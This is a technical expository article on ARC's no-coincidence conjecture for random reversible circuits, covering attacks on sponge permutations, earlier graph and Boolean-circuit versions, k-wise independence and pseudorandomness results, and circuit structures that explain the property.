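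In a sponge with 3n state bits and a capacity of n, a hit is a message block that returns the capacity to its starting value of zero. An attacker could put this block in front of another message, adjust that message's first block to cancel the leftover bits, and reach the same state as without the added block. Two different messages would then have the same hash, apart from complications with padding.

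Attackers have solved such problems for weakened versions of Keccak. The Keccak Team's *The Keccak Crunchy Crypto Collision and Pre-image Contest* offers prizes for finding messages that match a given 80-bit output, with a capacity of 160 bits and a reduced number of rounds. The best solution, from October 2025, covers five rounds of the 22-round permutation on an 800-bit state. Smaller states make the problem harder. With a 200-bit state, nobody has solved the three-round challenge, because each message block has only 40 free bits. ARC's circuits leave 2n input bits free and constrain only n output bits, so an attacker would have plenty of bits to adjust but would also face many more layers.

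Other permutations have turned out to be much weaker, including some designed for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. These permutations work on large numbers modulo a prime and use few multiplications, so that proofs about them take little computation. This design also lets an attacker write the CICO problem as a manageable system of polynomial equations. *Resultants Meet Resultant* (Bak, Bariant and colleagues, 2026) solves such systems with resultants, which combine two equations to eliminate one unknown. Its attacks break versions of the permutation Rescue designed for 128-bit and 256-bit security and, for the first time, some versions of Anemoi and Griffin with all their rounds.

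In November 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, offered bounties for CICO solutions to reduced-round versions of the permutations Poseidon and Poseidon2. Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2026) report solutions for several of the bounties in *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances*. For one family they needed only a known method for finding the roots of a polynomial in one unknown.

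These attacks show that a fast search for hits is possible when a permutation has enough algebraic structure, but they seem unlikely to work on ARC's random circuits. Each output bit of a three-bit bijection is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the input bits, so each layer can double the degree. The degree cannot exceed 299 on 300 wires, and nine layers could in principle be enough to reach that limit. ARC's circuits have 10,000 layers of independently chosen random gates, so there is no obvious small system of equations to solve.

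Cryptographers also consider an attack successful if it is clearly faster than the generic search. An algorithm that found hits in 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n would be a serious break of a hash function, but V could not use it, because 2^(n/2) still grows faster than any polynomial. To trivialise ARC's conjecture, the algorithm would have to run in polynomial time for every n and succeed on nearly all random circuits.

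## Why were earlier versions, on graphs and ordinary circuits, given up?

Before ARC settled on reversible circuits, it tried to state a no-coincidence principle for graphs, and then for ordinary Boolean circuits. The version for graphs was true, but for a reason too simple to be interesting. The versions for circuits failed because ordinary random circuits tend to lose information about their inputs.

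### Graphs with too many triangles

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and edges that join some of them in pairs. Hilton recalls that ARC first considered graphs with three groups of n vertices each and edges only between different groups. In a random graph of this kind, each of the 3n² possible edges is present with probability p, independently of the others. A triangle is three vertices, one from each group, with an edge between every two of them.

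ARC set p at about n^(−0.5). For n = 10,000, this is 1 per cent, so a random graph has about 3 million of the 300 million possible edges. One vertex can be chosen from each group in n³ ways, and each choice forms a triangle with probability p³. The expected number of triangles is therefore n^1.5, or a million for n = 10,000. The variance is about 4n^1.5, three quarters of which comes from pairs of triangles that share an edge, so the standard deviation for n = 10,000 is only about 2,000.

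ARC counted a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it had at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, where ε is any fixed positive number. That is on the order of n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the mean. If the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, the chance of this would be roughly e^(−n^(2+2ε)/8), so for large n one would not expect even one of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to have that many. ARC later applied the same test to P, comparing the improbability of P with the number of bits needed to select a circuit.

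As with P, the true probability is much higher, because some graphs have a structure that produces triangles. *Moderate deviations of triangle counts in sparse Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2023) considers several such structures in ordinary random graphs, including cliques (sets of vertices all joined to each other) and hubs (vertices joined to nearly all others). Suppose a three-part graph with n = 10,000 has ten million triangles instead of one million. The normal distribution gives this a probability of about 10^−4,400,000. But if 208 vertices from each group are all joined across groups, they alone form nine million triangles. This requires about 130,000 particular edges, and the probability that all of them are present is 10^−260,000.

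*Upper tails via high moments and entropic stability* (2019) proves that such structures are usually the reason for an excess of triangles. If an ordinary random graph has, say, 50 per cent more triangles than expected, it very probably contains a subgraph that closely resembles a clique, a hub or a combination of the two. This theorem is close to a no-coincidence principle, but it allows rare exceptions, and ARC wanted a statement about every graph with too many triangles.

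### A verifier for triangles

According to ARC's statement, for every ε > 0 there is a linear-time verifier V that takes a list of a graph's edges and an advice string. If n is large enough, every graph with at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles has an advice string, of length linear in the number of edges, that makes V accept. The probability that a random graph has any such string tends to zero as n grows.

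The limit on V's running time is essential, because a polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles. The obvious way is to take each pair of edges that meet at a vertex of one chosen group and check whether a third edge completes the triangle. A typical random graph has about n² such pairs. For n = 10,000, that is 100 million pairs, compared with 3 million edges.

Hilton's hint for a more general version also leads to a proof for triangles. Let A be a matrix with a row for each vertex of the first group and a column for each vertex of the second, where an entry is 1 if an edge joins the two vertices and 0 otherwise. Let B describe the edges from the second group to the third in the same way, and C those from the third to the first. The number of triangles T is then the trace of ABC, the sum of its diagonal entries.

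Now subtract p from every entry of A and call the result A′. This splits the count into two parts:

T = pW + tr(A′BC).

Here W is the number of two-edge paths from the second group through the third to the first. V can compute W quickly by multiplying, for each vertex in the third group, its number of neighbours in the first group by its number in the second, and adding up the products. In a random graph W is about n², so pW is about n^1.5, the expected number of triangles.

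The second part depends on the norm of A′, written ‖A′‖, which is the largest value that uᵀA′v can take for vectors u and v of length 1. Each vertex z in the third group contributes c_zᵀA′b_z to the trace, where b_z and c_z are lists of 0s and 1s that mark its neighbours in the second and first groups. This contribution is at most ‖A′‖ times the lengths of the two vectors. Adding up over all z and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

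|tr(A′BC)| ≤ ‖A′‖ × √(e(B) × e(C)),

where e(B) and e(C) are the numbers of edges that B and C describe. In a random graph, both are about n^1.5.

*Concentration and regularization of random graphs* (Le, Levina and Vershynin, 2015) reviews how large such norms are. If the average number of neighbours, d, is at least of order log n, the norm is very probably at most a constant times √d, even when different edges have different probabilities. In ARC's graphs, d is of order √n, so ‖A′‖ is at most of order n^0.25 and the second part is at most of order n^1.75, which explains ARC's threshold.

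A graph with n^(1.75+ε) triangles must therefore either have far too many edges or two-edge paths, which V can detect by counting, or have ‖A′‖ at least of the order of n^(0.25+ε). In the second case, the advice can be two vectors u and v that show the norm is this large, with their entries rounded to a few digits. V checks that the vectors have length at most 1, calculates uᵀA′v in about one step per edge and one per vertex, and accepts if the result is above n^(0.25+ε/2). In nearly all random graphs, the norm is too small for any pair of vectors to pass, so V meets the soundness requirement for all advice strings at once.

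For example, take n = 10,000 and divide each group into 100 numbered blocks of 100 vertices. Join two vertices from different groups exactly when their blocks have the same number. Every vertex then has 100 neighbours in each of the other two groups, which is the average for a random graph, and the numbers of edges and two-edge paths are also as expected. But each set of three matching blocks contains a million triangles, so the graph has 100 million instead of the expected one million.

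The advice can be two vectors, u and v, with entries of 0.1 for each vertex in block 1 and 0 for all others. The 10,000 edges between the two blocks each contribute 0.01 to uᵀAv, for a total of 100. Subtracting p from each entry of A lowers this to 99, whereas the norm for a random graph of this size is about 20. This proves that the graph is far from random. It does not prove that the graph has too many triangles, because the advice identifies only one set of blocks, with 1 per cent of the triangles.

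### Polygons, permanents and a domain that was too poor

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result from triangles to polygons with k sides. Their graphs have k groups of n vertices arranged in a cycle, with edges only between neighbouring groups. The number of polygons is again a trace, this time of a product of k matrices.

They also found a version for permanents. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products have a minus sign. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. Determinants are easy to compute, but Leslie Valiant proved that computing permanents is #P-complete, as Vaintrob explains in *Permanents much more than you wanted to know*. This makes computing permanents as hard as counting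 the valid certificates for any problem in NP, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

A permanent can be hard to compute exactly and still be easy to bound, so its hardness does not guarantee interesting coincidences. The permanent of an n × n matrix was already known to be at most the nth power of the matrix's norm. Berkowitz and Devlin (2016), in *A stability result using the matrix norm to bound the permanent*, show that the permanent is exponentially smaller than this bound unless nearly every row has an entry almost as large as the norm.

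A 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are each randomly 1 or −1 typically has a permanent around 10^79 and a norm of about 20. A permanent above 10^140 would be an outrageous coincidence, but the norm would then have to be at least 25, because the permanent is at most the norm to the 100th power, and 25^100 is about 10^140. V could compute the norm itself, so it would not need advice.

Hilton writes that the principle for triangles holds for "a relatively uninteresting reason", because the domain is not rich enough. ARC reached the same view of polygons and permanents. In the proof for triangles, a few simple counts and a large norm account for every excess, however the graph is built. Even there, the advice is barely needed, because a randomised algorithm could find suitable vectors in roughly linear time by starting with a random vector and repeatedly multiplying it by A′ and its transpose.

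Circuits allow far more varied explanations, because they can carry out any computation. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob imagines a circuit that checks the Riemann hypothesis over some finite range and outputs 0 if it holds there. Explaining why this circuit always outputs 0 would require the Riemann hypothesis. One easily checked number, such as a norm, seems unlikely to account for all such coincidences.

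ARC still lacks a good example between these extremes. In June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem about finding structure and turning it into advice. He thought good toy examples on simple models of computation would be "a huge win", and that continued failure to find them would be a bad sign.

### Circuits that always output 1

ARC's first conjecture about circuits concerned ordinary Boolean circuits with n input bits and one output bit. The outrageous coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. The requirements on V were the same as in the final version.

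If a random circuit behaved like a random function, this property would be rare enough. Each of the 2^n inputs would give 1 with probability ½, so all of them would give 1 with probability 2^(−2^n). But V could then meet both requirements without advice, by running the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accepting if the output was 1 each time. Every circuit that always outputs 1 would pass, and a random one would pass with probability 1/128, which is less than 1 per cent.

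The other problem is that ordinary random circuits do not behave like random functions. The Alignment Research Center points out that under some of the most natural distributions, such as circuits with many layers, most circuits give the same output on every input, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is not surprising.

If about half of all random circuits always output 1, the conjecture is false, because V must accept that half but the soundness requirement allows it to accept only 1 per cent. De Bona's wording, which applies soundness only to circuits without the property, would remove this contradiction. But most circuits without the property would then always output 0, and V could recognise them by trying a single input.

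### Why deep random circuits become constant

Ordinary gates can send two different inputs to the same output. Once this has happened to the values on all the wires of a circuit, no later layer can tell the two inputs apart. A circuit with two wires, a and b, shows how quickly inputs can merge. In this example, the first layer replaces the two bits with (a AND b, a OR b), the second with (a OR b, b), and the third with (a AND NOT b, b AND NOT a):

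| Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 | 00 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 00 |

The four inputs lead to three different states after the first layer, two after the second and one after the third, so the circuit is constant whatever gates follow.

This is also what usually happens when the gates are random. Suppose that each layer has two gates, each of which reads both wires and computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, chosen uniformly at random. For any two different states, each gate gives the same output with probability ½, so a layer merges them with probability ¼. Nothing can separate them again. The share of circuits that are constant therefore rises with depth:

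| Layers | Share of circuits that are constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 99.4% |

Wider circuits collapse by the same mechanism, but more slowly. Suppose that each gate reads two randomly chosen wires, and that the circuit is run on two different inputs. If the two states differ on a share δ of the wires, a gate reads at least one of those wires with probability 2δ − δ². Its outputs in the two runs then differ half the time, so the share after the layer is about δ − δ²/2. If the inputs differ on half the wires, the states after 100 layers differ on less than 2 per cent of them, or about six wires out of 300. Eventually, a layer passes on none of the remaining differences, and the two states are the same from then on.

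Not every kind of gate has this effect so quickly. In *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020) calculated which functions random layered circuits compute when each layer has infinitely many gates and the depth grows without limit. With only AND gates or only OR gates, all circuits end up computing the same function. For example, if half the wires carry a 1, a layer of AND gates leaves about a quarter with a 1, the next layer about a sixteenth, and so on.

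Majority gates, which output the value most of their inputs have, can instead make all Boolean functions equally likely. Mozeika and colleagues find that this happens if the circuit also receives the negation of every input bit and the two constants. A rough count for three-input gates shows why. Each wire feeds three gates on average, and a gate passes on a difference in one input if its other two inputs disagree, which happens about half the time. One difference therefore becomes 1.5 on average, so small differences grow instead of dying out.

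ARC acknowledges that "a clever choice of distribution" might avoid the collapse, and majority gates seem like a candidate. But avoiding the collapse would not have saved the first conjecture about circuits, because the test with seven inputs works better the closer random circuits come to random functions.

### Circuits that never output all zeros

ARC's next version was meant to make testing useless. It used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that a circuit never outputs the string of n zeros. As with P, if the circuit behaved like a random function, about 2^n inputs would give this string, so it would be outrageous if none did, but finding one by trial and error would take about 2^n attempts.

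But this version still used ordinary circuits, and the collapse is an even bigger problem here. About half of constant circuits with one output bit always output 1. A constant circuit with n output bits gives the same string for every input, and if that string is random, it is all zeros with probability only 2^−n. For n = 10, 1,023 out of 1,024 constant circuits would have the supposedly outrageous property of never outputting all zeros, and V would have to accept them all.

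This can happen even if the circuit does not become constant. Suppose n = 100 and the wires at some layer can carry only a million different combinations of values. The circuit then has at most a million different outputs. There are 2^100 possible output strings, so the chance that the all-zero string is one of the circuit's outputs is less than one in 10^24. The property is surprising only if a random circuit keeps a vast number of inputs distinct through all of its layers.

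Majority gates might help here, since they preserve differences better and testing is no longer an easy solution. But the result of Mozeika and colleagues describes single outputs of infinitely wide circuits. ARC would need polynomial-size circuits whose n outputs jointly behave randomly on all 2^(2n) inputs.

### How reversible gates keep inputs apart

Reversible gates prevent merging. In the example with two wires, if each layer is one of the 24 bijections on the four two-bit strings instead of a pair of arbitrary gates, the four inputs lead to four different states after any number of layers.

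ARC could not keep the old property unchanged, because a reversible circuit computes a bijection and so outputs all zeros on some input. Instead, ARC fixed n of the 3n input bits and looked at only n of the output bits, which turns the circuit into a function from 2n bits to n bits. P holds if this function never outputs all zeros, so it adapts the abandoned version's property to reversible circuits.

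The function itself is not reversible, since on average 2^n inputs share each output. But the circuit's other 2n output wires still carry the differences between these inputs.

Giving different inputs different outputs is necessary for random behaviour but not enough. A circuit made only of NOT gates does this, but two inputs that differ on a single wire give outputs that differ on only that wire. For P to be as improbable as ARC's calculation suggests, the random gates must also spread such differences across the whole circuit.

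## Do random reversible circuits behave like random permutations?

Random three-bit gates spread differences quickly. If two inputs to one of ARC's random circuits differ on a single wire, the gate on that wire turns two different three-bit strings into a random pair of different strings. The outputs differ on one wire with probability 3/7, on two with probability 3/7, and on all three with probability 1/7. If the inputs to a layer differ on a share δ of the wires, the outputs differ on a share of about (4/7)(1 − (1 − δ)³), which settles at one half over many layers. On 300 wires, a single difference spreads to about a third of the wires after 10 layers and nearly half after 15, and ARC's circuits have 10,000 layers.

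A circuit can spread differences and still be far from a random permutation. ARC's argument that P is outrageous draws on a model, a conjecture and some theorems, which deserve very different amounts of trust.

Modeling the circuit as a uniformly random permutation gives P a probability of about e^(−2^n). The model is not literally true, because there are far more permutations than circuits of this size. When n is at least 2, even circuits of unlimited size can't produce half of all permutations, those that take an odd number of swaps. A gate on three wires repeats the same rearrangement for every setting of the other wires. The number of settings is even, so the gate amounts to an even number of swaps, and so does any circuit made of such gates.

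The conjecture is that no efficient observer can distinguish random reversible circuits from random permutations. The Alignment Research Center's version says that the circuits are pseudorandom permutations once their depth is about n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nobody has proved that they are pseudorandom at any polynomial depth. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026) point out in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* that a proof would also show that P ≠ NP (where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, not ARC's property P).

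The theorems concern k-wise independence. A random permutation is k-wise independent with error ε if, for any k distinct inputs fixed in advance, the probability of any event involving their k outputs is within ε of its probability under a uniformly random permutation. This limits what an observer can learn from the k outputs, even with unlimited computing power. A pseudorandom permutation must look uniformly random on any polynomial number of inputs, but only to observers with limited computing power.

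### From Gowers to 2025

Gowers proved the first theorem of this kind in 1996. He applied random three-bit gates one at a time and showed that polynomially many are enough. For a fixed k, his bound grows roughly like m^8, where m is the number of wires (3n in ARC's circuits).

Most later work improved the lower bound on the spectral gap, which measures the share of the remaining deviation from uniformity that each random step is sure to remove. If the gap is g, about (mk + log(1/ε))/g steps reduce the error to ε. For single gates on randomly chosen wires, Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff raised the bound to about 1/(m²k²) in 2005. Brodsky and Hoory showed in *Simple Permutations Mix Even Better* that about m²k² gates suffice if the error need not be extremely small, and their later work gives a bound of about 1/(m²k).

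He and O'Donnell then turned to circuits whose wiring is fixed, with every gate on three neighbouring wires. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, extended this work to wires arranged in a two-dimensional grid. Leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors, their results are:

| Layout | Spectral gap of one step | Enough for k-wise independence | Error |
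|---|---|---|---|
| One gate at a time, on three random wires | 1/(mk) | m²k² gates | 2^(−mk) |
| One gate at a time, on three neighbouring wires | 1/(mk) | m²k² gates | 2^(−mk) |
| Layers of gates on neighbouring wires in a line ("brickwork") | 1/k | depth mk² | 2^(−mk) |
| Gates on neighbouring wires in a square grid | not used | depth √m × k³ | 2^(−√m × k) |

For the line and the grid, the depth can't grow more slowly with m, because information needs about m layers to cross a line of m wires and about √m to cross a grid. The proof for the grid uses more than a spectral gap, because a spectral gap alone always gives a depth of at least about mk.

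For randomly wired gates, *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) reduces the number of gates to about mk × log(1/ε). For fixed k and ε, this is nearly proportional to the number of wires. A circuit with far fewer gates would leave some wires untouched, so this bound is hard to improve much.

### What pairs of inputs reveal about P

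P depends on all 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. But independence between pairs of inputs is enough to show that P is rare.

Let X be the number of hits in a random circuit. Its average is 2^n. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average, and in particular

Pr[X = 0] ≤ Var(X) / (average of X)².

If all inputs were independent, the variance of X would be slightly less than 2^n. The variance depends only on pairs of inputs, so pairwise independence gives nearly the same value. For a random permutation, the variance is slightly smaller, because each hit uses up an output ending in n zeros and so makes other hits slightly less likely. The chance of no hits is therefore at most 2^n / 2^(2n) = 2^(−n). For n = 100, this is less than one in 10^30.

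The theorems give only approximate independence, so the error matters. There are fewer than 2^(4n) ordered pairs of relevant inputs, and an error of ε in each adds at most 2^(4n) × ε to the variance. When the average is exactly 2^n, as it is for ARC's circuits, the bound becomes

Pr[X = 0] ≤ 2^(−n) + 2^(2n) × ε.

An error of 2^(−3n) would at most double the original bound, but an error of 2^(−2n) would make the bound useless. A general-purpose error such as one in a million is far too large.

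The brickwork theorem easily meets this requirement. With m = 3n and k = 2, its error is 2^(−6n), which also shifts the average by a negligible amount. The grid theorem with k = 2 does not meet it, since for n = 100 its error is about 2^(−35) and the bound requires about 2^(−300). The grid theorem can still be used if we require independence among 18 inputs instead of two, which also lowers the error for pairs, but the required depth then grows roughly like m² instead of √m.

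Neyman had guessed that P holds for an exponentially small fraction of circuits. He thought a combinatorial proof was plausible, using the first layer's random assignment of wires to gates, but he had not worked it out. For sufficiently deep brickwork circuits, his guess follows from the theorem and Chebyshev's inequality.

Pairwise independence alone can't give a much better bound, as random affine permutations show. In these, each output bit is the XOR of some of the input bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1), possibly flipped. The outputs on any three distinct inputs have exactly the same joint distribution as under a uniformly random permutation. But finding a hit means solving n linear equations in 2n unknown bits, and the equations contradict each other with probability about ½ × 2^(−n). So even with perfect three-wise independence, P can hold with about half the probability that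 the Chebyshev bound allows.

If the error is small enough, four-wise independence improves the bound to about 3 × 2^(−2n), using the fourth power of the deviation from the average. For n = 100, that is about 2 × 10^(−60). In general, k-wise independence for even k gives a bound of roughly 2^(−nk/2), times a factor that depends on k.

### ARC's own circuits

None of the published theorems covers ARC's example distribution exactly. Each layer of ARC's circuits divides all the wires into random groups of three, whereas the theorems concern either single gates on random wires or layers with fixed wiring. ARC also draws each gate from all 40,320 bijections on three-bit strings, while many of the theorems use a smaller set of gates that change only one bit each.

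The difference in gates doesn't weaken the result, since a uniformly random bijection mixes its three bits at least as well as a gate from the smaller set. Such a bijection removes part of the deviation from uniformity and leaves the rest unchanged, and gates on separate wires don't interfere with each other, so a layer has at least the spectral gap of a single random gate. For pairs of inputs, the single-gate gap is some constant divided by n, which guarantees that the deviation shrinks exponentially in n over n² layers. But the bound on P requires a particular exponent, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant that determines it.

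For pairs, one can instead study ARC's layers directly. At every layer, each of the two strings is uniformly random by itself, so only the difference between them matters. Strings that agree on a group of wires still agree there after the layer, and if they differ, the new difference is equally likely to be any of the seven nonzero patterns. The main obstacle for a large circuit appears to be a difference confined to a single wire, which has probability 3/7 of staying confined to one wire at each layer. The chance that this continues for all 10,000 layers of a circuit with n = 100 is about 2^(−12,200), far below the required 2^(−300). A few hundred layers would probably be enough.

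This calculation indicates, but does not fully prove, that the bound of about 2^(−n) also holds for ARC's distribution. If it does, the share of circuits with P tends to zero, as Hilton expected, and ARC's and De Bona's wordings of the 99 per cent requirement are equivalent for large n.

### Why the chance cannot be as small as e^(−2^n)

More independence would lower the bound further, but no theorem of this kind can lower it to e^(−2^n) for circuits of polynomial size. The circuit that applies NOT to every wire has P, and polynomially many bits are enough to specify it, so for large n the probability of drawing that circuit alone is greater than e^(−2^n).

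In some circuits a single wire guarantees P, and these circuits raise the true frequency of P further, to at least about 10^(−15,441) for n = 100. If the pairwise bound holds, the true frequency in ARC's distribution lies between that number and 10^(−30).

These structured circuits also limit how much independence ARC's circuits can have. If they were k-wise independent with a small enough error for k well above 1,000, the bound on P for n = 100 would fall below 10^(−15,441), which is impossible. Deeper circuits could have more independence, but Gay and colleagues note that k-wise independence for a k that grows faster than every polynomial would require circuits of more than polynomial size.

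The random-permutation estimate is still useful as a measure of how surprising P would be in a circuit without any structure. But neither the theorems nor the pseudorandomness conjecture can show that random reversible circuits satisfy P with that frequency.

### The pseudorandomness conjecture after 2025

Under the usual definition of pseudorandomness, the conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations does not imply that P is rare, although Hilton calls the rarity of P "a very weak consequence" of it. One can give a uniformly random permutation property P by swapping the output of each hit with that of some other input, chosen so that no new hits arise. The modified permutation still looks random to every efficient observer, because the swapped inputs are about as rare as hits, and an observer who tries polynomially many inputs would almost certainly never find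 one.

An observer would need somewhat more than 2^n tries to notice that the hits are missing. The rarity of P follows if one assumes that even an observer with that many tries cannot distinguish random circuits from random permutations. The argument from pairs has the advantage of needing no unproved assumption about what is hard to compute.

Until recently, the k-wise independence theorems seemed to offer a route to pseudorandomness. In 2005 Hoory and colleagues conjectured that a composition of many independent, simple random permutations is pseudorandom if it is very nearly four-wise independent. If this were true, as He and O'Donnell pointed out, random brickwork circuits of depth about m would be pseudorandom permutations.

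The number four comes from affine permutations, which are three-wise independent but can be recognised from four inputs. For any inputs x, y and z, the output for x ⊕ y ⊕ z (their bitwise XOR) is the XOR of their three outputs. This test fails on four-wise independent permutations, and Gay and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that all known efficient attacks on them fail as well.

In December 2025, Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro disproved the conjecture in *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly*. They constructed a random permutation in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. Repeating it independently gives four-wise independence, but an efficient observer can still distinguish the result from a uniformly random permutation. Similar constructions exist for any other constant in place of four.

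In October 2026 Dujmovic and colleagues disproved the corresponding conjecture for quantum circuits. Their circuits consist mostly of Clifford gates, a family of quantum gates whose action on simple states is easy to recognise, with an occasional gate from outside the family. The outside gates are enough to match any fixed number of statistical moments of a random quantum operation, but too few to hide the Clifford structure. Dujmovic and colleagues suggest that independence among a growing number of inputs might be a better sign of pseudorandomness in reversible circuits, since their counterexample and the earlier one achieve this for only a constant number.

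Both counterexamples use specially designed distributions, so they do not show that ordinary random reversible circuits can be distinguished from random permutations. They remove an argument for the conjecture, which remains open.

There is also some positive evidence. He and O'Donnell show that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), then some distribution over reversible circuits of a fixed polynomial size is pseudorandom. So small reversible circuits can look random, under an assumption most cryptographers accept. But that distribution comes from a cryptographic construction, and the result does not show that independently chosen random gates work equally well.

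### Why the choice of gates matters

Everything above depends on which gates a random circuit may contain. Circuits made only of Toffoli gates leave the all-zero string unchanged, so they never have P, and a verifier that always rejects would make the conjecture true for them. They also leave every string with a single 1 unchanged, so each circuit has at least 2n + 1 hits.

The conjecture would still be trivial if the random circuits were limited to Toffoli gates but completeness covered all reversible circuits. V could run the circuit on the all-zero string and accept only if the output differed from the input. It would accept every circuit that satisfies P and reject every random Toffoli circuit.

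Testing random inputs would be very unlikely to reveal this defect. On 300 wires, only 301 of the 2^300 strings stay unchanged under every circuit of Toffoli gates. This is why the definition of k-wise independence covers every choice of inputs, not just typical ones.

The theorems of Gay and colleagues avoid the problem because their gates can flip a bit according to any of the 16 functions of two other bits. These functions include AND, which gives the Toffoli gate, and the constant 1, which gives NOT. Half of the 16 flip the bit when the other two are both 0, so the all-zero string does not stay fixed.

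The conjecture would be trivial if gates acted on only two wires. All 24 bijections on two-bit strings are affine, so every circuit built from them is affine too, and V could decide whether a circuit has P by solving linear equations, without any advice. Three is the smallest number of wires per gate that avoids this problem.

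## What structure can give a circuit the property, and how could advice show it?

ARC expects that every circuit with P has some structure that explains why it has P, and that most random circuits have no such structure. It gives three examples: a circuit with a NOT gate on every wire, one with a block of idle wires, and one with a built-in logical formula. The other circuits in this section are illustrations. For each structure, V needs a rule that accepts every circuit with that structure and almost no random circuits.

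### Bits that V can follow

A circuit with a NOT gate on each of its 3n wires flips every bit. An input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones, so there are no hits. In ARC's standard form, this takes one layer of gates that each flip all three of their bits, followed by n² − 1 layers of gates that do nothing. V can recognise such a circuit without advice. It could accept whenever every gate is one of these two kinds, and for n = 100 only about one random circuit in 10^4,300,000 would pass.

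A single wire among the last n gives the circuit the property if each gate on it either always leaves its bit unchanged or always flips it, and the number of flips is odd. The advice can specify the wire, and V then checks each gate on it and counts the flips. This saves V little work, because V could try all n wires without advice.

V can also follow the bit if it changes wires, as when a gate swaps two of them. The circuit has P if some bit starts on one of the last n wires, ends on one of them, and flips an odd number of times on the way. Of the 40,320 bijections on three bits, 3,456 (3 in 35) send a given input bit to one of the three outputs, intact or flipped, compared with 1 in 35 if the bit has to stay on its wire. For n = 100, about one random circuit in 10^10,668 has P because of such a bit, far more than the one in 10^15,441 for a bit that stays on one particular wire.

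### A parity that always flips

Sometimes V can't follow any single bit but can follow a parity, the XOR of several bits. The following circuit has six wires, so n = 2, and the relevant inputs have a 0 on wires 5 and 6. The right-hand column lists the wires whose parity after each gate equals the original parity of wires 5 and 6.

| Gate | Wires with the original parity |
|---|---|
| (start) | 5, 6 |
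| Swap wires 5 and 6 if wire 1 carries a 1 | 5, 6 |
| Flip wire 6 if wire 2 carries a 1 | 2, 5, 6 |
| Swap wires 2 and 5 if wire 4 carries a 1 | 2, 5, 6 |
| Flip wire 6 if wire 2 carries a 1 | 5, 6 |
| Flip wire 5 | 5, 6 (reversed) |

The parity of wires 5 and 6 is 0 at the start and 1 at the end, so the output never ends in 00. Neither wire's final value is fixed, since the input 110100 gives an output ending in 01 and 110000 gives one ending in 10.

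The advice can be the right-hand column. V checks it one gate at a time, which is easy because each gate acts on only three bits. For n = 100, the advice needs at most 300 bits for each of the million gates.

Random circuits almost never pass this check. If a parity involves some of the bits that a random gate acts on, the gate turns it into another parity with probability 1/5. Every layer contains at least one gate that acts on bits in the parity. There are fewer than 2^n parities to start from, so the average number that remain parities through all n² layers is below 2^n × 5^(−n²). For n = 100, that is less than 10^(−6,959).

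V could even find the parity without advice. If two parities survive a gate, their sum does too, so V can track all the surviving parities at once by solving linear equations. Advice matters only when no efficient method would find the structure.

### Idle wires

ARC's second example is a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and applies a permutation with no discernible structure to the other 2n. With the last n bits set to zero, this permutation has 2^n possible inputs, each with a chance of about 2^−n of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The average number of such outputs is therefore one, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) makes the same calculation for SHA-256, a hash function with 256-bit outputs. If its outputs behave like independent random strings, the chance that at least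 one 256-bit input hashes to all zeros is about 63 per cent.

In the full circuit, the first n bits can take any value without affecting the rest, so each hit of the smaller permutation produces 2^n hits. The average number of hits is still 2^n, as for an ordinary random circuit, but they now come in groups of 2^n. There is therefore one group on average, and it is not surprising if there are none.

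This works only if the gates neither change nor read the first n bits. If the gates read those bits, each of the 2^n settings of the bits could select a different permutation of the remaining strings. Each permutation would have a 37 per cent chance of producing no hits, and P would hold only if none of them produced a hit. If the permutations were independent, the probability of this would be (1/e)^(2^n), as small as for a random circuit.

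V has to accept every circuit with idle wires that has P, and it could reject the others only if it could tell the two kinds apart. A hit would prove that a circuit lacks P, but V can't search 2^100 inputs for one, and anyone who wants V to accept the circuit will leave it out of the advice. There is also no reason to expect a short certificate that a patternless permutation has no hits. The Alignment Research Center concludes that the idle wires "ought to be enough" to make V accept. V then accepts the whole family, although about 63 per cent of its members have hits.

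The loss of soundness is negligible if V accepts every circuit in which no gate changes any of the first n wires, even if some gates read them. A random gate leaves one given wire unchanged with probability 1/70, two given wires with probability 1/2,520, and all three with probability 1/40,320. The probability per wire is highest in the last case, at about 1/34, the cube root of 1/40,320. With n such wires and n² layers, V accepts at most about 34^(−n³) of random circuits, which for n = 100 is less than one in 10^1,500,000.

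### A formula inside the circuit

ARC uses its third example to show that deciding P is coNP-hard. The example divides the input into three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The circuit leaves x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z unless x satisfies a logical formula. If z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when x satisfies the formula. The circuit therefore has P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

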